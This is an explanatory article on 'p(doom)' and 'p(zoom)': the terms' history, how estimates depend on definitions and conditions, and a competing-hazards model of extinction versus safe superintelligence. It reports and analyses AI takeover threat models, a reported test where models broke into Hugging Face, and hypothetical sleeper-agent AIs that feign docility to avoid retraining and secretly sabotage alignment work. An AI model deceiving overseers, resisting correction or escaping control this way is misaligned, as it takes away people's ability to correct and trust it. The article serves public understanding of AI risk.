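# P(doom) and p(zoom): estimating whether advanced AI causes extinction or safe superintelligence comes first

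## What the two probabilities are and where they came from

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably bad, permanent outcome. The term dates from 2009 and now appears in ordinary newspapers. P(zoom) is a person's estimate of the probability that safe superintelligence will arrive before AI causes human extinction. This term is rare and has no settled usage, so most readers will encounter the idea without the label, in arguments that advanced AI is more likely to save humanity than to end it.

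Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions also require that the system improve itself, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* does, but self-improvement is only one route to superintelligence, and a contested one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers, or humanity, intend. A superintelligence counts as safe only if it is aligned.

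### Subjective probability

Both quantities are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief expressed as numbers. *What is "p(doom)"?*, from the explainer site AISafety.info, illustrates the idea with a sports match. Someone who gives team A a 20% chance of winning should be willing to bet against it at 4 to 1, risking $4 to win $1. By their own estimate they would break even on average, winning $1 four times in five and losing $4 once in five. These odds show how strongly the person expects one outcome over the other, even if the two teams have never met and there are no past results to consult. In general, the fair odds against an event of probability p are (1 − p) to p, so a p(doom) of 10% corresponds to 9 to 1 and a p(doom) of 1% to 99 to 1.

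A frequency, unlike a degree of belief, comes from counting cases. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* recalls John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Similarly, a 10% frequency means that about a hundred of every thousand cases end badly. A 10% belief about human extinction isn't based on such a count. The number of past human extinctions is zero, and it could hardly be anything else, since someone has to be alive to do the counting. Extinctions of other species, or events that killed large numbers of people, can provide a base rate, though *What is "p(doom)"?* recommends treating such rates with skepticism. Two people can look at the same evidence and arrive at 2% and 50% without either having miscounted.

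Humanity surviving the century wouldn't show that a 10% estimate of extinction was wrong either, because anyone who held it already thought survival was more likely. The usual check on everyday forecasts is calibration, which means collecting all the events to which a forecaster gave 10% and seeing whether about a tenth of them happened. This tests the forecaster's habits across many questions, but not the single estimate about extinction.

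Much of the public alarm about p(doom) comes from mistaking a belief for a measured frequency. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers would assume the figure came from tests and crash records. In an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. The distinction is fair but offers limited comfort, because being unsure whether a technology is safe is not a reason to go ahead with it.

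The betting definition also fails here, because nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. A LessWrong post, *how to define p doom and why it matters*, observes that the price of such a bet is zero whatever people believe. Scoring forecasters on their record has a similar problem, because someone who always answers "0%" will have the best score for as long as anyone is alive to check it.

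As a substitute, the post imagines a genie who offers to replace the world's actual future with the spin of a wheel, which lands on "lose" with probability p and on "win" otherwise. No one should accept at p = 1, and anyone who sees any danger at all should accept at p = 0. Anyone who would accept at some value of p would also accept at every lower value, so each person has a single crossover point, which the post takes to be their p(doom).

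This works only if the "win" the genie promises is worth no more than the future the world would get anyway by avoiding doom. Let doom be worth 0, the wheel's "win" 1, and an ordinary doom-free future v. A person whose actual p(doom) is q should spin whenever 1 − p is greater than (1 − q)v, so the crossover is p = 1 − (1 − q)v. If v is 1, the crossover is q, as intended. If q is 10% and v is 0.8, the crossover is 28%, which overstates the person's p(doom) because they value the prize more than an ordinary doom-free future.

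*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reports that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) describes the figures as best guesses that experts give because they have little evidence to go on. People's answers also vary with what they happen to be thinking about that day.

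Numbers make people's views easier to compare, because "I'm optimistic" can mean under 1% to one speaker and under 20% to another. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%.

### The argument for extinction, and the hopeful alternative

Most of the numbers are based on the same causal story. Developers build AI that is far more capable than people, but it ends up with goals they did not intend. It pursues those goals at people's expense, and people cannot correct it or shut it down. Many people who give estimates also count a second path, in which people use powerful AI as a weapon. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists misuse and loss of control as the two broad routes that experts worry about.

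Each step of the main story is disputed. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extended from animals through people to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. This seems to answer the conceptual objection, since one can rank the models without a theory of what intelligence is. Pinker's point about experiment still holds in a weaker form, because even a superhuman chemist has to wait for reactions to finish, which affects how fast a system could turn intelligence into power.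 People who expect this to happen fast usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build stronger versions of itself before people can understand them.

The second step requires only indifference and great power, not malice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that human beings consist of useful resources and depend on many more, so a superintelligence with other uses for those resources could quickly leave humanity extinct. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher most closely associated with the argument, who writes that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else." The argument depends on the system having a goal that more matter and energy would always serve. A machine that finished its task and stopped would have no use for anyone's atoms,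 and much of the dispute is over which kind of machine current training methods are likely to produce.

People may also be unable to correct an advanced AI. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book that campaigns against building superintelligence, includes a statement that people will be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so today's alignment techniques will not scale. The reasoning is that a person who judges an AI's work can reward only what they can assess. The site has a cause to promote, but people inside the industry hold the same view. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that month that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds one without more robust alignment. This leaves open the possibility that alignment research succeeds.

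*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes two groups of experts, those who see AI as a controllable tool and give low figures, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. If that is right, experts disagree more about the second and third steps than about the first. Someone can expect superintelligence within a few years and still have a p(doom) close to zero.

In the hopeful story, developers also build AI far more capable than people, but alignment succeeds and the system pursues the goals they intended. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that AI could become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, and Common Dreams quotes his hope for a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment". He called this future possible, but thought it would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path.

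A system that does better research than the best scientists could also reduce dangers that have nothing to do with AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, complains that talk of AI has distracted people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In the optimistic scenario, an aligned superintelligence would help with these. It could also reduce AI risk, for instance by finding flaws in its successors before anyone runs them. The word "before" matters so much in the definition of p(zoom) because a world that already had safe superintelligence would be much better defended against later threats. It is also possible that neither event happens, so the two probabilities need not add up to 100%.

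### History of the term

Long before the term "p(doom)" existed, Alan Turing warned that people should expect "machines to take control", as *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) notes. The earliest known use of the term is in a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer from Boston, posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. LessWrong is a discussion site at the centre of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in reasoning well under uncertainty.

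Tyler was replying sceptically to a post in which Yudkowsky wondered whether Earth might be one of the planets that fail, and described the coming of AI as a race between developers who take enough care and developers who do not. Tyler thought humanity was in a rather good position. He noted that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and that the Doomsday Clock had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over fifty years. He asked why people so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suspected that people who want to save the world need it to be in danger, and that frightening figures sell, citing the attention that the astronomer Martin Rees won with a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*. In this first known use, p(doom) covered the end of the world from any cause, and it was only later restricted to AI.

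For years, "p(doom)" was an in-joke among rationalists and a convenient shorthand among AI researchers. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* credits Yudkowsky with making the term popular. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, answered questions about the risk on LessWrong and put it at about 5% to 50%. On 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, the blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed estimates from 2% to over 90%, all from people who already took the danger seriously.

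In 2023, GPT-4 and warnings from prominent scientists brought the term p(doom) to a wider public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which modern AI runs, left Google that year and spoke about the danger. Many people still found the subject absurd. That spring, a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die because of AI, and she could not help laughing. Krueger, an AI researcher, answered in *New Scientist* that unfortunately it was not. In January 2024, Isaac King argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that people who work on AI risk should drop the term, partly because it had come to mean so many different things.

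Interest then fell. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the people predicting catastrophe seemed for most of two years to be losing the argument, while attention went to AI's economic promise. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. Later disclosures described hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that drew over 110 million views, and a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, supported the warning and gave his own p(doom). Within weeks Harford called the term "suddenly mainstream" in the *Financial Times*. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an October essay strongly opposed to the whole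 practice of giving such estimates, acknowledged that they were shaping public debate and policy to an unprecedented degree.

By December 2026, AI systems were also working as autonomous agents, breaking into computer networks and speeding up AI research. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The extinction scenario requires more capable systems. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, and lists what they would have to do much better: plan over long periods, hide their actions,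 evade oversight and resist attempts to shut them down.

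## Defining p(doom): the event, the deadline and the conditions

A p(doom) has no definite meaning until the person giving it specifies what counts as doom, the deadline, and what the estimate assumes about the world in the meantime. Harford recounts that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, asks forecasters for an objective measure and a deadline, because nobody can hold an expert to a claim as vague as "this country may soon have a currency crisis". Estimates of AI risk also need stated assumptions, because nobody yet knows whether anyone will build superintelligence or how governments would respond.

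Published figures often omit most of this. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, lists the p(doom) of five well-known people, from above 0% for OpenAI's Sam Altman to above 95% for Yudkowsky, with no deadline for any of them. The article also misstates a deadline. It correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is above 10% "within the next decade", which in September 2026 meant by 2036, but restates it a few lines later as a claim about 2030.

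If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would imply only about 4% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by 2030 would require more than twice the hazard rate, which is the chance of the event in a given year if it has not happened yet. But people who worry about superintelligence mostly expect the danger to jump once such a system exists, so no formula can convert Hubinger's figure for the decade into his figure for 2030.

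Longer deadlines cause similar problems. "This century" can mean by 2100 or within a hundred years, and according to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills everyone. Someone who thinks today's language models are a dead end, but whatever replaces them will be hard to align, could reasonably give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

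### What counts as doom

The same method can give very different estimates for different events. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used precedents for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations, as base rates. Different ways of combining the precedents gave averages of about 0.03% to 4% for AGI causing human extinction by 2070. The averages for AGI taking control of the resources that humans now hold were about 16% to 26%.

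Even when doom means extinction, the definition must say whether everyone has to die. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. He calculates that lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average, which is true only if the event kills everyone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, also include futures in which almost all humans die. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everybody but keep a few thousand people alive for study could truthfully answer "about 0%" under Gowers's definition and give a very high number under Critch and Tsimerman's.

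The distinction between takeover and extinction probably matters most, because many people use the words as if one implied the other. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, the chance of literal extinction would be around 25%, and the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive. "Extinction" here means that, because of the takeover, every human is dead within 300 years of it.

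Industrial expansion accounts for the largest part of the 25%. AIs building factories and power plants at enormous speed might boil the oceans or use up the biosphere, which would kill everyone unless the AIs had some reason to prevent it. But even a faint preference for human survival might be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Redwood Research therefore gives extinction by this route only 15%. It adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself.

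The estimate depends heavily on that faint preference, which Redwood considers about 85% likely. One reader who accepted the rest of the argument put the likelihood at no more than 10% to 15%, reasoning that if developers had managed to make AIs care about people at all, the AIs would probably not have taken over. Another objected that people would fight back once they saw the oceans disappearing, so the AIs would either lose early or exterminate them. This reader expected 89% of people to die after a takeover. These are guesses, but they show how widely two people with the same p(takeover) can differ on what would happen to humanity afterward. At Redwood's rate, a 40% chance of takeover means a 10% chance of extinction through takeover.

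Wider definitions count any existential catastrophe, which in the usual technical sense means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if people survive. Permanent disempowerment qualifies, but a collapse of civilization from which people recover does not, although many listeners would call that doom. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* invented a conversation to show how different definitions can cause misunderstanding. Alice and Bob both think that humanity will very probably lose control of its future without dying out. Alice counts this as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only deaths, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely, but he thinks it 95% likely and is willing to accept it. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is whether disempowerment is an acceptable consequence of building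 AI.

### Christiano's figures

In 2023, Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for several versions of doom. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way within the same ten years.

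These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some futures twice. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. Another 15 points cover futures with neither takeover nor mass death that still go permanently wrong, for instance because people create a lasting dystopia or make unwise commitments they cannot undo. Sorting the same figures into categories that don't overlap gives this:

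| Christiano's 2023 estimates | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive those ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but irreversible damage | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The remaining 54% covers futures without irreversible damage in that period. Christiano could therefore have honestly answered "what is your p(doom)?" with 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these is a probability of extinction, since by "most humans" he meant more than half. The table also slightly simplifies his views, because a takeover might kill most people after the ten years, though he thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within them.

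He warned that only the 15% had much to do with his job, that he might say 33% one day and 66% another, and that readers should treat the figures as having half a significant digit. The figures are also three years old. His September 2026 warning about losing control of superintelligence doesn't show whether he has changed his mind. It sounds far more pessimistic than the 22%, but it assumes that alignment does not improve, and the 22% was not conditional on that assumption.

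Separate figures also allow comparisons between people who define doom differently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a much lower p(doom) than Christiano, but extinction by 2050 makes up a larger share of it. On the podcast *Doom Debates*, he gave a p(doom) of about 12% and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, which is at least three quarters of his p(doom). For Christiano, the share can hardly exceed 20/46, or 43%, and is probably well below that, because the death of most people need not mean extinction and powerful AI might arrive too late to cause it by 2050.

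### Conditional and unconditional estimates

Christiano's deadline runs from the arrival of powerful AI, so his figures leave open when, in calendar years, any of this would happen. A figure with a calendar deadline has to include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in time. If "built" means that someone builds it before the deadline, and the vertical bar means "given that", the relation is:

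P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom | built) + P(not built) × P(doom | not built)

Carla, a hypothetical forecaster with a deadline of 2035, thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligence by then. If they do, she puts the probability of doom at 40%. If they don't, she still puts it at 5%, because people might use weaker AI to start a pandemic. Her unconditional p(doom) is 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.12. She can answer 12% when one journalist asks for her p(doom) and 40% when another asks how likely doom would be if a company built superintelligence. Both answers are true, but anyone who saw them without the questions would think she had changed her mind.

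David also has a p(doom) of 12%. He is 90% sure that someone will build superintelligence by 2035, but he puts the chance of doom at only 13% if they do and 3% if they don't, which gives 0.90 × 0.13 + 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.12. Carla considers superintelligence three times as dangerous as he does. If she agreed with him about how soon it will arrive, her p(doom) would rise to 36.5%, even if her views on alignment stayed the same. All the terms must also use the same deadline. Extinction in 2037 does not count towards either person's figure, even if the system that causes it was completed in 2034.

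The same arithmetic works for any other condition, including how people respond to the danger. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work, and at 75% if developers make almost no effort. Someone who considered only those two futures and thought them equally likely would report 41%, which doesn't show that the risk is about ten times lower with cooperation.

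In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China reach a verified agreement to slow down. *AI 2040*, a scenario by his team at the AI Futures Project, describes such an agreement, under which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team thinks something like this is 5% to 20% likely. Under current conditions, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, AIs would more likely than not turn on people. That is a different event from total catastrophe, so combining these estimates into one p(doom) would require a further assumption about how often one leads to the other.

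Christiano's figures already allowed for people doing their best to prevent disaster. When readers asked about a world without that effort, he raised his probability of takeover by human-built AI systems from 15% to about 50%, and said it would eventually reach 80% to 90% if the lack of effort continued indefinitely. One reader gave a figure of over 95% for a world in which policy fails. Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a coherent condition, though, because companies would fix some of the problems just to have a product they could sell.

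Assumptions about technology raise a similar difficulty. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. This would distinguish how hard the problem is from how competently people will handle it. A critic replied that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because the techniques will have changed by then, and that people would quote the higher figure as a forecast. Both objections seem right, but the separation is still useful as long as the assumption is stated alongside the number.

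Listeners can make the opposite mistake with low figures. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggested that some optimistic forecasters already expect governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, anyone who cites their forecasts as a reason not to regulate is arguing against the regulation that made those forecasts low.

### The case for dropping the term

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King first objects that the term is ambiguous, because it can refer to questions that depend on different disputes. Whether AI will kill everyone within ten years may depend on whether language models can lead to AGI at all, while the risk given superintelligence depends on how hard alignment is. People who don't say which question they are answering can argue at length about different things.

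King also thinks the term is bad for persuasion. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and most find the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so presenting the two together makes it easy to reject both. Campaigners convinced the world to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroid impacts seriously without insisting that the public reason in percentages. He would rather get people used to probabilities on harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party, and just tell a general audience that AI is risky. He also says p(doom) has become a sign of group membership, which lets opponents treat "doomers" as a single group and dismiss them all when one of them argues badly.

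Commenters disputed the advice about persuasion more than the complaint about ambiguity. One argued that "it's risky" invites the reply that every technology is risky and people are still here, which can only be answered by discussing how likely the harm is. The same commenter thought that believing AI may well kill everyone sets a person apart far more than using any abbreviation does. King answered that people often react to a familiar label before they consider the idea. Neither offered evidence about real audiences.

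Yudkowsky also dislikes the term, according to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He objects first that a useful estimate would depend on what people do. He also says that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, as Carla and David do, and that most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful number. Forcing rough intuitions into numbers may distort them. He thinks p(doom) works in practice like an astrological sign. He would instead ask people for the smallest policy they think would prevent extinction.

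The complaint about action seems the most serious. Someone may have a low p(doom) because they think racing ahead is so obviously dangerous that humanity will slow down. A listener who hears only "2%" may conclude that there is no need to slow down. A high figure can also mislead, by making catastrophe sound like something nobody can prevent.

Defenders reply that a forecast can include the forecaster's own choices, and that one person's best efforts would hardly change the overall probability. That is a good answer for most individuals, but a weaker one for the head of a company or a government. If such a person announces that rivals will never slow down, the rivals have less reason to try, which makes the forecast more likely to come true.

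Readers of the post pointed out that Yudkowsky's replacement question is also ambiguous. The policy could be a treaty, a national law or an agreement among laboratory heads, and "prevent" could mean reducing the risk to 10%, to 1% or to zero. Several readers also saw no reason to stop asking for a p(takeover), at least from people who work on preventing one. Those people need such estimates to decide which situations to prepare for, and writing several down lets them check whether the estimates are consistent.

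Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, defends p(doom) as a crude first question. He grants that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time, but more than a third of his guests reject the question or answer far outside the range from 10% to 90%. He says a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had answered above 90% and Ball below 0.1%. Definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but they could easily explain the difference between Christiano's two figures, 20% and 46%.

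*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to governments using such estimates, however carefully people define them. The wording of a survey question can also change the answers. But most of the confusion that King and Yudkowsky describe goes away if people give a few more facts with the number.

### How to state an estimate

A usable statement needs only five lines. Carla's might read:

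- Event: AI, or people using AI, causes the death of every human.
- Deadline: the end of 2035.
- Estimate, allowing for the response she expects: 12%, with anything from 5% to 25% seeming reasonable to her.
- Superintelligence: 20% likely by the deadline, with extinction at 40% if someone builds it and 5% if nobody does.
- Response: 3% if there is a verified international slowdown, which she considers 25% likely, and 15% if there is not.

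Readers can check the last two lines against the estimate, since the weighted average in each should equal it. Here, 0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% and 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 15% both equal 12%. If David filled in the same lines, he would also write 12% for the estimate, and the two of them could argue directly about the 40%.

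## Defining p(zoom) and relating it to p(doom)

P(zoom) has no settled definition, and writers who want a hopeful counterpart to p(doom) have usually invented their own. In June 2023 Gary Grossman, an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, proposed "P(solution)" in VentureBeat, meaning the probability that AI can help with threats such as climate change and pandemics. He put it at about 80% and his p(doom) at about 5%. Both outcomes are possible, since AI could help stop a pandemic in 2030 and still kill everyone in 2045. P(zoom) instead depends on whether safe superintelligence arrives before AI causes human extinction.

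### What counts as safe

A safe superintelligence has to be aligned, but alignment alone does not make it safe. Misuse is one of the two broad routes to doom, and a superintelligence that carried out a terrorist's wishes would be aligned with the terrorist. A safe superintelligence would also have to stay aligned while it improved itself and built successors. Either it or society would have to cope with other superintelligences built with less care.

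People also disagree about how much power humans should keep. Wang, Meta's AI chief, rejects any "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams, so he would presumably object to government by AI even if everyone lived well under it. Behrens, Alfour and Miotti describe a "dominance doctrine", the expectation that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralize every opponent's defences easily. If that happened and the AI obeyed its owner perfectly, the owner's engineers could report complete success even though nearly everyone else had lost control of their future.

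Extinction is much easier to recognize than safety, because safety depends on everything the system will do from now on, including in situations it has never encountered. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes an extinction scenario in which AIs that are not yet ready to act pretend to be docile tools. Years of good behaviour would then not show whether the system was safe.

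McAleese (2022) suggests one possible standard in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which is to treat the alignment problem as solved once the risk from the arrival of superintelligence falls to about 1 in 1,000. This is a sensible target, but it makes zoom depend on an estimate. Two people watching the same system could disagree about whether zoom had happened because one put the remaining risk at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 10. They would also have trouble settling the disagreement with data because, as the economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

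A forecasting question could instead use a waiting period, and count a superintelligence as safe once it had operated for ten years without trying to seize power or helping anyone commit mass murder. Judges could apply that rule, but they would record the event ten years late, and they would wrongly count a deceptive system as safe if it waited more than ten years to do either.

McAleese also argues that safety is harder to achieve than danger. Building a harmful superintelligence requires only working out how to make one, while building a safe one also requires solving alignment, so a careless developer has less to do in a race. He compares this to nuclear fusion. Physicists built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but no power station yet runs on controlled fusion. The comparison probably overstates the gap for AI. Bomb makers didn't need controlled fusion, but an AI company needs its product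 to do roughly what customers ask, so it solves part of the alignment problem. People disagree mainly about whether that part is enough for superintelligence.

### Doom and zoom as competing events

Medical statisticians have a standard way to handle two events when whichever comes first rules out the other. For example, a patient admitted with COVID-19 ends the hospital stay by either dying or going home alive. *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* gives the formula for events with constant rates, and the same formula works for doom and zoom.

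Let d be the hazard rate of AI-caused extinction and z the hazard rate of safe superintelligence, both per year and both applying only while neither event has happened. The chance that neither has happened by year t is e^(−(d+z)t). For doom to strike in the moment just after t, the world has to have got that far without either event, so the chance is d × e^(−(d+z)t) times the length of the moment. Adding up all the moments until year T gives:

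P(doom first, by year T) = d/(d+z) × (1 − e^(−(d+z)T))

The formula for zoom has z instead of d in the numerator. Over a long enough period, the exponential term approaches zero, so the eventual chance that doom comes first is d/(d+z).

Suppose that d is 1% and z is 3%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate. After 20 years, the chance that one of the two events has happened is 1 − e^(−0.8), or about 55%. A quarter of that is doom (about 14%) and three quarters is zoom (about 41%). The remaining 45% is the chance that neither has happened yet. Over a long enough period, the chances would approach 25% for doom and 75% for zoom.

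Halving both rates gives about 8% doom, 25% zoom and 67% neither by year 20. The eventual split is still 25 to 75. Halving only one of the rates does change it:

| Invented yearly rates | Doom first by year 20 | Zoom first by year 20 | Neither by year 20 | Eventual doom / zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1%, z = 3% | 14% | 41% | 45% | 25% / 75% |
| d = 0.5%, z = 1.5% | 8% | 25% | 67% | 25% / 75% |
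| d = 1%, z = 1.5% | 16% | 24% | 61% | 40% / 60% |
| d = 0.5%, z = 3% | 7% | 43% | 50% | 14% / 86% |

(The third row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

In this model, zoom prevents later extinction. If safe superintelligence could never arrive, a 1% yearly hazard of extinction would produce an 18% chance of doom by year 20, and doom would eventually be certain. The chance by year 20 is 14% instead because safe superintelligence sometimes arrives in time to prevent extinction.

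Halving both rates lowers the chance of doom within 20 years from 14% to 8%, but the whole reduction comes from delay. The blogger Scott Alexander reasons similarly in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause, yet leaves his p(doom) at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the outcome, which doesn't lower a p(doom) with no deadline. Delay does lower a p(doom) with a deadline, and anyone who expects to be alive in year 20 may care about the difference. Whether delay is worth its drawbacks is a separate question.

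### Where the constant rates come from, and where they fail

The formula works only if the rates stay constant and safe superintelligence ends the risk. Neither assumption is obviously true.

A constant rate makes most sense if nearly all the danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that someone builds the first superintelligence, and a 75% chance that it is safe if they do. Then z is 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%, and d is 0.04 × 0.25, or 1%, as in the worked example. Halving the chance of arrival halves both rates but doesn't change their ratio, which depends only on how likely the superintelligence is to be safe. The 25% is a conditional probability of doom given superintelligence, like the 40% estimated by Carla, the hypothetical forecaster.

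McAleese treats superintelligence as what Bostrom calls a step risk. The danger jumps when someone takes the step, and waiting longer beforehand doesn't add to it. Asteroids, by contrast, are a state risk, because the danger adds up for as long as people are exposed to it. Gan applies the same distinction to AI but includes both kinds of risk. Training a stronger model with unknown properties is a step risk, and the danger depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Running existing models is a state risk, because every extra month gives them more chances to act against their developers' intentions.

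A slowdown could therefore correspond to different rows of the table, depending on where the danger comes from. If progress ran at half speed and all the danger came from steps, both yearly rates would halve, and the eventual chance of doom would stay at 25%. If all the danger came from exposure to existing systems, z would halve while d stayed at 1%, and the eventual chance of doom would rise to 40%. Both calculations assume that nobody uses the extra time well. Safety research during the slowdown could lower d by making each step less dangerous, or move some probability from d to z by making alignment more likely to succeed.

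The rates are also unlikely to stay constant as AI improves. Gan models the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, using the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible loss of control. Since a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), the cumulative hazard is ln 4, or about 1.39. Spread evenly over the 18 months, it would be about 0.08 a month. But without any protection from safety research, the final model's hazard is about 57 times a ceiling of close to 0.01 a month, or roughly 0.6 a month. Most of the danger comes near the end of the period, so a yearly rate estimated from today's models would miss it.

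The two rates probably also rise together, because the same research brings both safe and unsafe superintelligence closer. The eventual outcome depends on the ratio of the rates, which the formula doesn't determine. Estimating that ratio requires an argument about which kind of AI is likely to come first.

### Alexander's race

Alexander made such an argument in March 2023, in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*. He accepted for the sake of argument that an AI could have a single inhuman goal and be clever enough to invent weapons that kill everyone. But such an AI would have to do this alone and in secret while people tried to stop it, which even Einstein or von Neumann could not have managed. Many generations of weaker AIs should come first, some as clever as the greatest human scientists, and people could get useful work from them.

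These weaker AIs would also have much better working conditions, because people would give them computing power, data and experiments, while a hostile AI would have to hide. The question is therefore whether AI that can kill everyone under the worst conditions arrives before AI that can work out how to prevent this under the best ones. Alexander expected the AI that can prevent it to arrive first, and put his p(doom) at about 33%.

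He imagined several ways the weaker AIs could help. Millions of copies, doing the equivalent of centuries of human research, might solve alignment outright. Developers might learn from each generation's failures and find fixes that mostly work on the next. A frightening failure might persuade people to slow down. AIs only slightly weaker than the hostile one might defend against it, for instance by developing vaccines for a pathogen before the hostile AI could use it. Only some of these lead to zoom. A slowdown leaves the world with neither extinction nor safe superintelligence, and good vaccines keep people alive without making anyone's superintelligence safe.

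The pessimistic version of the story is the same except that some of the helpers are sleeper agents. Alexander imagines that developers train an AI to make cake, but it ends up wanting a particular arrangement of sugar and fat molecules that cake only partly provides. If it started making what it wanted, people would retrain it, so it makes excellent cake and waits. If people asked such an AI to solve alignment, it would give them a solution that was convincing, easy to use and wrong. If they asked it to defend against a hostile successor, it could secretly help the successor instead.

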